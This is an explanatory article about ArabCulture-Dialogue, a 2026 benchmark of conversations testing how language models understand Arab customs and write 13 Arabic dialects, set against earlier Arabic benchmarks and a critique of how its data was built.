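# ArabCulture-Dialogue: a test of how well AI models understand and speak 13 Arabic dialects

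## Arabic, its dialects and the benchmark announced in August 2026

ArabCulture-Dialogue is a set of 6,942 short conversations about everyday customs in 13 Arab countries. It tests how well AI language models handle Arab culture and Arabic as people speak it at home. Half of the conversations are in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the shared formal language of newspapers and schools, and the other half are the same conversations in the dialect of the country concerned. Sixteen researchers created it, fourteen at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, one at IBM Research AI and one at the American University in the Emirates.

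The best models picked the culturally right reply from three options about 94% of the time. When the researchers told the same models to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, an automatic language identifier matched the result to that country only about half the time.

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) by Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 30 April 2026. The team presented it in San Diego at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on the computer processing of language, held from 2 to 7 July. The university published its own account, MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026), on 8 July. The work became news on 16 August, when the Emirati state news agency WAM reported it with comments from co-authors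 Fajri Koto and Muhammad Dehan Al Kautsar. Aletihad's *MBZUAI develops landmark benchmark to bridge cultural, dialect gap in Arabic AI* (2026) carried the report in English, and Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. ذكاء اصطناعي يتعلم التحدث بلهجات العرب* (2026) ran a fuller version in Arabic. Both newspapers repeated WAM's description of the benchmark as the first of its kind, and both called the San Diego meeting the 63rd when it was the 64th.

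### Standard Arabic and the dialects

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but hardly any of them grew up speaking Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Children learn their local dialect from their families and MSA at school. As adults, they use MSA to read the newspaper, follow the television news and write job applications, and dialect to bargain, joke, quarrel and message friends. Linguists call this arrangement diglossia. The two also blend, and an educated speaker in a radio interview may shift from one towards the other and back within a sentence.

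A man who wants to go home would put it like this in MSA and in four of the dialects:

| Variety | In Arabic script | Pronunciation | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد أن أذهب إلى البيت الآن | urīd an adhhab ila l-bayt al-ān | I-want that I-go to the-house now |
| Egyptian | عايز أروح البيت دلوقتي | ʿāyiz arūḥ il-bēt dilwaʾti | wanting I-go the-house now |
| Syrian | بدي روح عالبيت هلق | biddi rūḥ ʿa-l-bēt hallaʾ | my-wish I-go to-the-house now |
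| Moroccan | بغيت نمشي للدار دابا | bghīt nemshi l-ed-dār dāba | I-wanted I-go to-the-house now |
| Emirati | أبا أسير البيت الحين | aba asīr il-bēt il-ḥīn | I-want I-go the-house now |

The vocabulary differs most visibly. The five lines contain five ways to express wanting and five words for "now", and these are among the most common words in any language. Grammar differs too. MSA needs a linking word, *an*, between "I want" and "I go", while the dialects put the two verbs side by side. The Moroccan verb *nemshi* begins with an *n*, which marks "I" across North Africa. The same *n* marks "we" in Cairo, in Damascus and in MSA, so an Egyptian could take *nemshi* to mean "we go".

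Pronunciation also differs. In MSA the letter qāf stands for a *k* made far back in the mouth. In Cairo and Damascus it has usually become a catch in the throat, and in much of the Gulf a hard *g*. Neighbours mostly understand one another despite all these differences, but speakers from opposite ends of the Arab world can struggle. Many Moroccans can follow Egyptian speech because they grew up with Egyptian films and television, but Egyptians find Moroccan harder because they have had much less exposure to it.

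No dialect has a fixed spelling, because the schools, publishers and government offices that settle how people spell work in MSA. People who type in dialect improvise. The Syrian word for "now" comes from an older phrase containing a qāf, so some writers keep that letter (هلق), while others write the catch in the throat that they hear (هلأ). Readers understand both without noticing the difference, but a program that compares strings of letters counts them as different words.

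Word counts from the benchmark give a rough idea of how much these varieties of Arabic differ. Al Kautsar and colleagues found 22,116 distinct word forms in the MSA half and 30,894 in the dialect half, although the dialect half is slightly shorter. Fewer than four in ten of the dialect forms also occur in the MSA half. The researchers suggest that the dialects' lack of a spelling standard may explain the larger vocabulary. Within a single country, though, the two halves are about equally varied. The Egyptian conversations, for example, contain 4,246 distinct forms in MSA and 4,100 in dialect. The surplus appears only when all 13 countries are combined, so it probably has more to do with differences in vocabulary and spelling between the dialects than with inconsistent spelling within any one of them.

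### The 13 countries

The benchmark takes one dialect from each of 13 countries, and the researchers report some of their results by region:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| North Africa | Algeria, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia |
| Nile | Egypt, Sudan |
| Levant | Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria |
| Gulf | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Yemen |

The benchmark covers 13 of the Arab League's 22 members, leaving out Bahrain, Comoros, Djibouti, Iraq, Kuwait, Mauritania, Oman, Qatar and Somalia. Iraq is the most serious gap because it has by far the largest Arabic-speaking population of the nine, and dialectologists usually place its speech in a separate Mesopotamian group, which the benchmark does not sample. Omitting Comoros, Djibouti and Somalia matters less for a test of dialect, since most people there have a first language other than Arabic.

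Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that "country dialect" is a simplification. In Saudi Arabia, for example, people in the centre speak Najdi Arabic and people in the west speak Hijazi, while speech in the east has much in common with that of the neighbouring Emirates. A test with one Saudi dialect and one Emirati dialect sets a sharp boundary where speakers hear a gradual change. The region names are also imprecise, since Yemen counts as "Gulf" but has no coast on the Gulf.

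### How a test of a language model works

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produces the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Any ability it has in an Arabic dialect comes from the text it has processed, not from rules that someone wrote into it.

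A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models under the same conditions so they can compare the results. An earlier MBZUAI article, *A new standard for evaluating Arabic language models presented at ACL* (2024), explains that benchmarks are needed because a model may have trained on text in a language without being competent in it.

The first of the three tests in ArabCulture-Dialogue is multiple choice. MBZUAI gives an example set at a wedding in the Emirates, where a man walks among the guests with a *mabkhara*, a small incense burner. A friend from abroad asks what the man was doing. The correct reply is that he was perfuming the guests to honour them, rather than disinfecting the hall or putting on a folk performance, which are the wrong options.

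Each question has three options, so random guessing would get about 33.3% right on average. The MSA half contains 3,471 questions, enough that luck would rarely move a guesser's score more than about a point and a half from that figure. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks evenly at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. A score of 50% then corresponds to answering only a quarter of the questions without guessing, and a score of 94% to answering about 91% that way. Real models do not guess so evenly, because they can often rule out one option and choose between the other two, but the correction shows why 50% is a weak result.

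In the other two tests, the model writes its own text. It either translates a conversation between MSA and a dialect or adds a line to a conversation in a dialect that the researchers name. The model doesn't choose from a list of options, so there is no chance level to subtract, and many different answers can be good. The researchers have to judge the quality of the writing, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

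The researchers tested twelve models. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and users send it text and get text back. The other ten are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights, the billions of numbers that hold what a model has learned. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patients' messages abroad, and a university can train it further on Moroccan or Sudanese text. Three of the ten are general multilingual models. The other seven are Arabic-centric, meaning they were built or adapted mainly for Arabic, and include Jais from Abu Dhabi, ALLaM from Saudi Arabia and Fanar from Qatar.

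Al Kautsar and colleagues limited all ten open-weight models to between 7 and 9 billion weights so that they could compare them fairly. OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their models, which are almost certainly far larger. When closed models beat open ones on this benchmark, the results therefore cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences between them.

### Why models lean towards the standard language

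Most of the Arabic that developers can collect in bulk is MSA, which appears in edited text such as news sites, books, encyclopaedias and official documents. Dialect is mainly spoken, or written in private messages and social media posts that are harder to obtain and messier to use. Al Kautsar and colleagues write that researchers have long favoured MSA because its spelling is fixed and it is readily available, and have often treated dialect as a problem to solve by converting it into MSA. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), a study of how models treat varieties of Egyptian Arabic, also describes MSA as much better represented than dialect in training data.

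Al Kautsar went further, telling WAM that models train almost exclusively on MSA, according to Aletihad. That is too strong a claim for some Arabic-centric models. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* lists two Jais models as trained on a variety of dialects, and such training seems to affect what a model writes. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) compared models translating from English into dialect. Jais-2-70B-Chat, which had substantial dialect text in its training, outperformed general-purpose systems and wrote markedly more dialectal Arabic, while EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, a multilingual model, tended to drift into standard or mixed forms. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the Jais model is also nearly eight times the size of the EuroLLM model.

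*Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) found no evidence that the lean towards MSA comes from models turning dialect into MSA internally. The study gave five open models the same travel phrases in MSA and in the dialects of 25 cities, and examined the lists of numbers that each model computes for every word as the text passes through its layers. If MSA served as a hub, the numbers for dialect words should resemble those for the matching MSA words more than those for their own dialect. Instead, each of the 26 varieties attracted about 0.038 of the total, which is an even split. The dialects overlapped heavily, but no single variety was central.

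So the preference for MSA probably arises when a model selects the words for its answer. Sallouh and colleagues name three possible causes but could not separate their effects: the larger share of MSA in the training text, its fixed spelling, and training in which developers reward certain answers over others. Spelling could contribute by dividing a dialect word's probability among several forms. If half the writers in the training text spell the Syrian word for "now" one way and half another, each spelling gets only half the probability, while the MSA word's probability is undivided, so a program that favours the likeliest next word will tend towards MSA. Sallouh and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the five models were small and already dated by 2026. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model must use MSA as an intermediate step to process dialect.

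### What a user loses

A reader with a good education loses little meaning when an answer is in MSA instead of dialect, and would want MSA for a letter to a ministry. MSA is harder for people who left school early, since school is where they would have learned it. If a chatbot explains a prescription to them in MSA, the language of the evening news, they may well be unsure what to take.

Tone suffers in either case. Al Kautsar and colleagues point out that dialects carry idioms, humour, forms of politeness and social norms that MSA often lacks. Al Bayan gives the example of a model that can describe an Emirati wedding in detail, including the dress and the proper congratulations, but loses its fluency when asked to phrase those congratulations as Emiratis would.

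Answering in the wrong dialect is a different failure from falling back on MSA. MBZUAI mentions a reply meant to be Emirati that sounds Saudi. An Emirati would understand every word but hear at once that the speaker was from somewhere else. With more distant dialects, such as Moroccan Arabic in reply to an Iraqi, the listener may not understand the answer.

According to Aletihad, Koto took this as a warning to anyone who builds Arabic-language AI that a system which "supports Arabic" does not necessarily understand Arabic across its dialects and the cultures and identities tied to them. Al Kautsar was more hopeful about cultural knowledge. He said the models already have it and sometimes need only a little guidance, because accuracy improved when the researchers told a model which country and region a conversation came from.

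Koto reports that the strongest models still scored in the mid-90s on the multiple-choice test when the conversation was in dialect instead of MSA, and did much worse only when they had to write dialect themselves. For those models, the warning applies more to speaking dialect than to understanding it. For several small open-weight models it applies to both, since their multiple-choice scores were close to chance in both MSA and dialect.

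## What earlier tests of Arabic models had measured

Before 2024, most tests of what language models know in Arabic were translated from English and kept an American view of everyday life. *ArabicMMLU* (2024) used real exam questions instead. Fajri Koto, later a co-author of ArabCulture-Dialogue, and his colleagues collected more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions in MSA from eight countries. The questions ranged from primary-school arithmetic to driving tests and bar exams. MBZUAI reported that GPT-4 answered 72.5% correctly and Jais, the best open model, 62.3%. The team could not tell how much of GPT-4's score came from working out the answers and how much from memorising questions already in its training data.

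More than half the questions were about topics specific to the Arab world, such as its history and law. But exams cover what schools teach, which doesn't include everyday knowledge such as what goes on top of koshari.

### ArabCulture: customs in the standard language

A year later, several of the same researchers created a test of that kind of knowledge. *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture* (Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues, 2025) introduced ArabCulture, the set of questions that the 2026 team expanded into dialogues. The researchers hired 26 people to write the questions, two from each of the 13 countries. Each writer had to be a native speaker who had lived in the country for at least ten years and whose parents came from there and still lived there.

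Each writer produced 150 short stories on set topics, such as wedding food, burial rites or what people do on the way to work. A story consisted of an opening sentence and three possible second sentences. All three had to be grammatical and free of contradictions, but only one could fit the country's customs. In an Egyptian example that Sadallah and colleagues print, Asmaa prepares koshari, a dish of rice, lentils and pasta, for lunch. The model must choose whether to top it with hot sauce and tomato sauce, with taro, or with peas. Egyptians eat all of these, but they put the sauces on koshari.

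A member of the research team from each country then checked the stories, and 3,606 of the planned 3,900 remained. Each writer answered the questions of the other writer from the same country, with the options shuffled, and could look things up. The team discarded the 124 questions that the second writer got wrong, which left 3,482, so the published human score is 100%. A fairer figure is 96.6%, the share of questions on which the two writers agreed before the discards.

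The writers worked from their own knowledge rather than copying from websites, so the models in the study are unlikely to have been trained on the questions. Newer models may have been, because the team put the whole set online in 2025.

Sadallah and colleagues say they tested 31 models, although their results list 34. They ran most of them in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model saw three lettered options and its answer was the letter to which it gave the highest probability. In the completion version it saw no letters. The researchers joined the opening sentence to each ending in turn and took the combination that the model found most probable. These are some of the scores with English instructions and no mention of the country:

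| Model | Type | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 88.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Multilingual | 80.1% | 40.1% |
| AceGPT-v2-32B-Chat | Arabic-centric | 79.7% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Multilingual | 75.4% | 39.9% |
| SILMA-9B-Instruct | Arabic-centric | 71.5% | 32.7% |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct | Arabic-centric | 67.4% | 37.7% |
| Jais-v3-30B-Chat | Arabic-centric | 60.1% | 33.3% |
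| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Multilingual | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| Random guessing | | 33.3% | 33.3% |

MBZUAI's *Measuring cultural commonsense in the Arabic-speaking world with a new benchmark* (2025) reports that multilingual models did better than Arabic-specific ones, and that Llama 3.3 scored 79.6%. In the published results, however, that score is listed for AceGPT-v2-32B-Chat, a model adapted for Arabic, which came within half a point of a multilingual model more than twice its size. Some Arabic-specific models did badly, but whether a model was Arabic-specific or multilingual predicted little about its score.

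The choice of method affected scores more than almost any difference between models. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored well when it picked a letter and very poorly when it completed a sentence. Some of the low multiple-choice scores also seem to result from the test format. Five quite different models scored exactly 34.3%, which a model would get by always picking the same letter if that letter were correct for 34.3% of the questions. Two of the five were "reasoning" models, which normally write out their thoughts before they answer. The test read off the probability of a letter, which gave them no room to reason, so their poor results are weak evidence that cultural reasoning differs from the kind used in mathematics, which is how Sadallah and colleagues interpreted them.

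A smaller experiment also showed that scores on a test like this depend heavily on how researchers collect the answers. The researchers had three Arabic-centric models write out an answer with a reason for 200 of the questions, and marked the answers by hand. Jais rose from about 40% under the letter method with Arabic instructions to 72%, while SILMA fell from 73% to 67%. For the same reason, the scores of the small open models in the 2026 benchmark call for caution.

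Models generally did worse on customs particular to one country than on shared customs, and this finding carried over most directly to the later work. The writers who checked the questions also marked whether each custom might hold elsewhere, and the team added a second round of marking. One vote for "shared" was enough to class a custom as shared. For Egypt and Sudan, GPT-4o got 97.8% of the shared customs right but 87.1% of the country-specific ones. For the Levant, it fell from 93.2% to 83.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell by 17 points. GPT-4o's scores hardly differed in North Africa. Models probably do better on shared customs because a custom that a dozen countries share turns up in text from all of them.

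The labels are not very reliable. The checkers marked 75.5% of the Yemeni questions as country-specific but only 5.9% of the Jordanian ones. Jordan shares a great deal with its neighbours, but a difference that large probably also reflects how strictly people in each country applied the label. The published total is also 46%, while the regional figures work out at about 36%. The finding still holds because it also appears within countries, where the same people did the labelling. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did worse on country-specific customs in 12 of the 13 countries, and GPT-4o did worse in nine.

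Sadallah and colleagues deliberately wrote everything in MSA. If they had used 13 dialects, a wrong answer could have meant either that the model did not know the custom or that it did not understand the sentence. They accepted that some customs, especially idioms, lose something outside their own dialect. Sadallah told MBZUAI that a dataset in the dialects might come next.

### Questions asked in dialect

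Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) had already put test questions into dialect in *AraDiCE*. They took existing tests of reading, factual knowledge and common sense, most of them in English, and used software to translate them into MSA and then into Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. Native speakers, 32 in all, corrected the results, which came to about 45,000 items. On one set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3 scored 85% in English, 74% in MSA, 73% in Egyptian and 71% in Levantine, so its score fell far more from English to MSA than from MSA to either dialect. The small gap between MSA and the dialects may understate the difficulty of real dialect, because text machine-translated from MSA can stay close to MSA even after a person has corrected it.

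AraDiCE also included a small cultural test. It asked 30 questions about each of six countries in that country's dialect, 180 in all, on subjects such as food, public holidays and geography, where the answers differ between countries. When asked for the highest mountain in Jordan, Llama 3 named one in Saudi Arabia. The test combined culture with dialect well before ArabCulture-Dialogue did, but with only 30 questions per country, a single answer changes a country's score by more than three percentage points.

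PALM (2025) was much larger. Its 44 authors, from across the Arab world, wrote more than 10,000 instructions with responses, partly in MSA and partly in dialect, on 20 cultural topics and all 22 Arab countries. Closed models generally did well, while small open ones did poorly. Models seemed to do better on Egypt and the Emirates than on Iraq, Mauritania or Yemen. PALM covers more countries than ArabCulture-Dialogue, which leaves out two of those last three.

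PALM's dialect data is less dependable. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2026), in *AMIYA Shared Task*, wanted to reuse PALM for a contest in dialect writing and found that many sentences labelled as dialect were in MSA. They filtered them with ALDi, an automatic score that runs from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for fully dialectal text, and kept only sentences above 0.5. That left 649 Moroccan sentences but only 141 Saudi ones. A model's score on the "dialect" part of PALM therefore partly reflects how well it handles MSA.

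In *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) avoided both machine translation and doubtful labels. They paid native or near-native speakers to translate 3,135 exam questions from English into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, and included MSA and English versions for comparison. All 19 open models they tested, which had 1 to 13 billion weights, did worse in every dialect than in MSA. The questions were the same in every version, so the language must account for the drop.

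When native speakers checked a sample of the translations, the Emirati ones scored lowest, partly because some used Saudi words instead of Emirati ones. The team had the Emirati translations revised. If paid human translators make this mistake, it is less surprising when a model's Emirati replies sound Saudi.

The subject matter also affects how dialectal a text can be. Saudi was the dialect closest to MSA in vocabulary in these exam questions, but an earlier study of travel phrases had placed it much further away. Altakrori and colleagues suggest the technical content may explain the difference, and they had told their translators to keep MSA terms where those sounded natural. The test isolates the effect of dialect well, but on subjects where dialect matters least, such as virology and American foreign policy, which few people discuss in pure dialect. It also covers no Arab customs.

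*MuDRiC* (2025) is closer to everyday life but has a similar weakness. It adds dialect sentences, translated from MSA, to a test in which a model judges whether a sentence makes sense. Native speakers spot-checked 50 sentences in each dialect. The MSA sentences came from an English test, so they test general common sense and reveal little about a model's knowledge of Arab customs.

Bhatti and Alam's *Beyond MCQ* (2025) removed the answer options and had models answer cultural questions in their own words. Al Kautsar and colleagues, who later borrowed that paper's grouping of countries into regions, report that models did worse on open-ended questions and in dialect. Some drop was to be expected without options, because a model can no longer find the right answer by ruling out two wrong ones.

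None of this displaced the exam. HELM Arabic, a leaderboard that Stanford University launched in December 2025, still included ArabicMMLU among its tests.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

Most of these tests measured whether a model understood dialect. Mousi and colleagues also tried to test whether models could write it, but when they prompted models in a dialect and asked for a reply, the models often explained the prompt instead. The researchers switched to a multiple-choice version in which the model picked the reply in the right dialect, which again tested recognition rather than writing.

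Mousi and colleagues used translation to better compare how well models understand dialects with how well they produce them. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Jais scored 40.2 from Egyptian into English but 1.2 from English into Egyptian. AceGPT, another Arabic-centric model, scored 39.8 and 3.8, and the pattern was the same for Gulf and Levantine. They concluded in 2024 that models are better at understanding dialects than at producing them.

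BLEU exaggerates the gap because Egyptian Arabic has no fixed spelling, so even a good sentence may match the reference in few places. But spelling alone is unlikely to lower a score to 1.2.

Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) made this their main subject a few months later in *AL-QASIDA*. They tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kuwait, Morocco, Palestine, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Syria. In one task, they wrote to the model in a dialect and checked whether it answered in the same dialect. In another, close to the named-dialect task of the 2026 benchmark, they asked in English for an answer in a particular dialect, such as Moroccan Arabic.

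To score the answers they multiplied two numbers. One was the ALDi score, for how dialectal the text was. The other was the probability that an automatic identifier gave to the right country:

score = ALDi × P(right country)

Suppose a model has to write in Syrian dialect and produces a sentence with an ALDi score of 0.9. If the identifier gives Syria a probability of 0.4, Jordan 0.3 and Palestine 0.2, the sentence scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, even if a Syrian would find nothing wrong with it. Many short sentences are equally good in several neighbouring countries. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work by Amr Keleg (also a co-author of ArabCulture-Dialogue) and others, who found that 66% of one such identifier's apparent errors were not errors. They therefore also calculated a score that adds up the probabilities for the whole region, which in this example would be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

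Almost every score was below 50% when the request was in dialect. When it was in English, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half of the dialects. Yet native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic who rated answers from GPT-4o and Cohere's Command-R+ found them fluent and responsive to the request, so the models had understood the dialect but replied in the wrong variety of Arabic.

That variety was mostly MSA. The overall score correlated with the ALDi score at 0.99 for requests in English and 0.91 for requests in dialect. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the overall score is the ALDi score multiplied by the identifier's score, so a text in pure MSA always scores zero. But the researchers also read the answers and found that the models wrote pure MSA by default.

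AL-QASIDA had reported the central contrast of the 2026 benchmark more than a year earlier. Robinson and colleagues attributed it to the models' tendency to avoid dialect even though they can write it. One of the researchers chatted with GPT-4o in Egyptian and repeatedly asked it to reply in Egyptian. GPT-4o said in MSA that it would, but didn't give a satisfactory Egyptian answer until the fourteenth turn.

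Robinson and colleagues had three further pieces of evidence. The raters did not judge answers less fluent when they were more dialectal. Command-R+ did better in every comparison when five sample exchanges came before the request, which would be hard to explain if the model simply lacked the words. The base version of Command-R+, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, kept to the user's dialect better than the finished version. Robinson and colleagues suspect that this later training teaches models to prefer MSA, because the examples people write for it tend to be formal.

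The first two hold up better than the third. Base models often repeat what they have just read, and repeating a dialect prompt looks like writing dialect. The researchers removed exact copies but concede that repetition still helped the base model. Llama 3.1 did about equally well before and after its instruction training, so the change seen in Command-R+ does not happen in every model. The human ratings also come from only three raters and cover only two dialects. Reluctance is a good explanation for GPT-4o's results in Egyptian, since the model could evidently write Egyptian when pushed. For Sudanese or Algerian, a model may well lack the words too.

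In *JEEM*, Kadaoui, Atwany and colleagues (2026) found a difference of that kind between dialects. They collected 2,196 photographs of daily life in Jordan, the Emirates, Egypt and Morocco. Local speakers described each picture in MSA and in dialect, and wrote and answered 10,890 questions about the pictures. Culture also affected what people recognised in the pictures. The Emirati recognised Omani halwa, a dark Gulf sweet, but the Egyptian and the Moroccan took it for chocolate.

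The researchers then had GPT-4o and five open models describe pictures in each dialect, and asked people to rate how authentic the dialect sounded. GPT-4o's averages, next to its ALDi scores, were:

| Dialect | Authenticity, rated by people (1 to 5) | ALDi (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 4.45 | 0.50 |
| Moroccan | 4.41 | 0.45 |
| Jordanian | 3.27 | 0.20 |
| Emirati | 2.20 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o wrote Moroccan about as convincingly as Egyptian, even though Moroccan is the dialect furthest from MSA in the vocabulary comparison by Altakrori and colleagues. Emirati is much closer to MSA, yet when GPT-4o tried to write it, the result was almost pure MSA. Distance from MSA therefore doesn't explain why a dialect is hard for a model to write. The amount of written dialect available for training is a more likely explanation, though JEEM did not measure it.

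The Emirati raters may also have been stricter. An open model called Palo wrote only MSA for all four countries. Egyptians and Moroccans rated its fluency above 4.5, while Emiratis rated it 1.16. The Emiratis seem to have marked MSA down as unnatural, while other raters judged it as correct Arabic. Stricter rating cannot explain GPT-4o's ALDi score of 0.03, because that score is computed automatically.

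### The claim to be first

Papers in this field often claim to be first, but the claims depend on their qualifiers. Mousi and colleagues called AraDiCE the first effort, to their knowledge, to build dialect benchmarks for Arabic language models. A year later, Altakrori and colleagues presented their benchmark as the first "unified, human-curated resource" for measuring how well models understand dialect.

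When WAM called ArabCulture-Dialogue the first of its kind, it left the qualifiers out. Al Kautsar and colleagues are more careful. They say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first dataset to test reasoning about Arab culture in dialogue, across both MSA and regional dialects. The earlier tests compare as follows:

| Test | Subject | Variety of Arabic | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabCulture | Customs of 13 countries | MSA | One sentence, three endings |
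| AraDiCE, cultural part | Food, holidays, geography and similar | Dialects of six countries | Single questions |
| AL-QASIDA | General requests | Eight country dialects | Single requests and translations |
| PALM | 20 cultural topics | MSA and dialects | Instruction and response |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | Academic and professional subjects | MSA and five country dialects | Single multiple-choice questions |
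| *MuDRiC* | General common sense | MSA and several dialects | Single sentences |
| Beyond MCQ | Culture | MSA and dialects | Single open-ended questions |
| JEEM | Photographs of daily life | MSA and four country dialects | Captions and separate questions |
| ArabCulture-Dialogue | Customs of 13 countries | MSA and 13 country dialects | Conversation of about six turns, three replies |

None of them contradicts the narrow claim. PALM is the closest in subject matter and covers more countries, but it consists of single exchanges. In JEEM, people ask questions and get answers, as in a conversation, but its designers told them to make each question independent of the others. Al Kautsar and colleagues also mention NileChat, a 2025 project that supplies conversational data rich in dialect, and say that it does not show people working out cultural norms from one turn to the next.

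The ArabCulture-Dialogue paper overstates the gap it fills. Its introduction says that existing tests of cultural reasoning consist entirely of isolated multiple-choice questions in MSA, but a page later it describes AraDiCE and PALM as cultural tests with prompts in local dialects. The second description is right, so the new elements are the conversations and the matching MSA and dialect versions for all 13 countries.

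## How the dialogues were written and checked

Al Kautsar and colleagues had an OpenAI model turn each ArabCulture question into a short dialogue in MSA. They then paid 26 native speakers, two from each country, to correct the dialogues and translate them into their own dialects. The model added the conversation, but the cultural content came from the people who wrote the ArabCulture questions, who had already decided what the custom was, which answer was right and which two were wrong.

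### The annotators

Each annotator had to be native to the country, have lived there for more than ten years, know its customs well and have finished high school. They also had to be fluent in both MSA and the local dialect. The researchers held workshops, wrote guidelines and reviewed practice dialogues from the annotators before the main work began. They forbade annotators to use language models at any stage, but do not describe any way of enforcing the ban.

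The whole dataset cost about $10,000. Even if all of that went to the annotators, they received only about $385 each on average. An average annotator revised and translated about 134 dialogues, checked a similar number by the other annotator from the same country, and later reviewed about 800 answer options. The researchers say they paid everyone fairly, and wages differ widely among the 13 countries. Still, less than $3 per dialogue, including its translation, doesn't pay for much careful editing.

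### From a question to a dialogue

The OpenAI model used the opening sentence and three answers of an ArabCulture question to draft a conversation in MSA and three possible replies to end it. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in MSA and Arabic Dialectal Dialogue* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), the conference proceedings version of the paper, includes the finished dialogue about the incense burner at an Emirati wedding.

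Saeed asks Obeid how the wedding was, and Obeid says that it was wonderful and that many relatives and friends came. Saeed has heard that Obeid did something special before the songs began. Obeid confirms it and says that honouring and welcoming guests is one of their customs. Saeed then says he saw Obeid carrying the incense burner and asks what he was doing with it. The model under test has to choose Obeid's answer:

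- A. I passed oud incense around the guests to perfume them.
- B. I passed oud incense around the guests to disinfect them.
- C. I passed oud incense around the guests as a traditional show.

The two annotators from each country divided its dialogues equally, so one person revised each draft. That person corrected the language, made the conversation sound more natural and checked that it fitted the country's customs. The same person then translated it into dialect, with instructions to write as people talk and not word for word. Some of the wording of the wedding dialogue changed a good deal:

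| English | MSA | Emirati |
|---|---|---|
| many | الكثير (al-kathīr) | وايد (wāyid) |
| friends | الأصدقاء (al-aṣdiqāʾ) | الربع (ir-rabʿ) |
| yes | نعم (naʿam) | هيه (hēh) |
| I saw you | رأيتك (raʾaytuk) | شفتك (shiftak) |
| what were you doing | ماذا كنت تفعل (mādhā kunta tafʿal) | شو كنت تسوي (shū kint tsawwi) |

The translator also changed the grammar of the replies. In MSA, Obeid's wrong answer uses a stiff noun phrase, "as disinfection". In Emirati it becomes "so that they'd get disinfected", with the everyday word *ʿashān* for "so that".

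The other annotator from the same country then checked that the translation used the dialect consistently, described the custom correctly, contained nothing offensive and matched the meaning of the MSA version. Review by someone from the same country is a useful safeguard, since paid translators working on an earlier benchmark had put Saudi words into Emirati sentences. But each country had only two annotators, who reviewed each other's work, and nobody else read all of it. If both had the same habit, such as preferring formal words, neither was likely to notice.

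The research team then drew 50 dialogues at random from each country, 650 in all, nearly a fifth of the total. They had annotators revise any that were not good enough. *MuDRiC* also used spot checks of 50 sentences per dialect, but for ArabCulture-Dialogue a second native speaker had already read every translation. Al Kautsar and colleagues do not report how many of the 650 dialogues failed, so it is hard to estimate how many faults remained in the rest.

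### Two ways to guess the right answer

When the team inspected the early drafts, they found two faults that would let a model score well without knowledge of the customs. In some dialogues, an earlier line gave the answer away. If Obeid had mentioned that the guests smelled lovely afterwards, for example, a model could choose A by connecting "smelled" with "perfume". The question would then test easy reading comprehension instead of knowledge of Emirati weddings.

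The other fault was that the right reply often differed from the wrong ones in tone or structure. It might be longer, for example, or begin with a common conversational phrase. If the right reply were the longest in 60% of the questions, a program that always picked the longest would score 60% without reading the conversations. A language model might benefit in the same way even if it had never seen the answers, because the correct option in ordinary exams is also often the most carefully worded.

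The annotators had instructions to remove both faults when they revised the drafts, but the first round of checks revealed more replies with mismatched styles. The team therefore added a stage in which the annotators revised all three replies to every dialogue, in MSA and in dialect, to make them similar in length, tone and structure. The replies in the wedding dialogue now begin the same way and differ only at the end.

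Stopping a conversation from hinting at the answer is harder. Before Saeed asks his question, Obeid says that the custom honours and welcomes guests. Perfume could do that, but disinfectant is unlikely to, so someone who has never been to a Gulf wedding can rule out B. C is still plausible, because Obeid calls it a custom and it took place just before the songs. A reader who can only rule out B has an even chance of being right. This is one of 3,471 dialogues, and the researchers may have chosen it because it is easy to explain to foreigners.

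Two simple experiments would show how much guessing is still possible. In one, a model would see the three replies without the conversation, and a score clearly above 33.3% would mean that the wording of the replies still hints at the right one. In the other, people who know no Arab customs would answer the questions in translation. Al Kautsar and colleagues do not report either experiment or a score for Arab readers. Sadallah and colleagues had a second person from the country answer every original question, but the new conversations and rewritten replies did not get this check.

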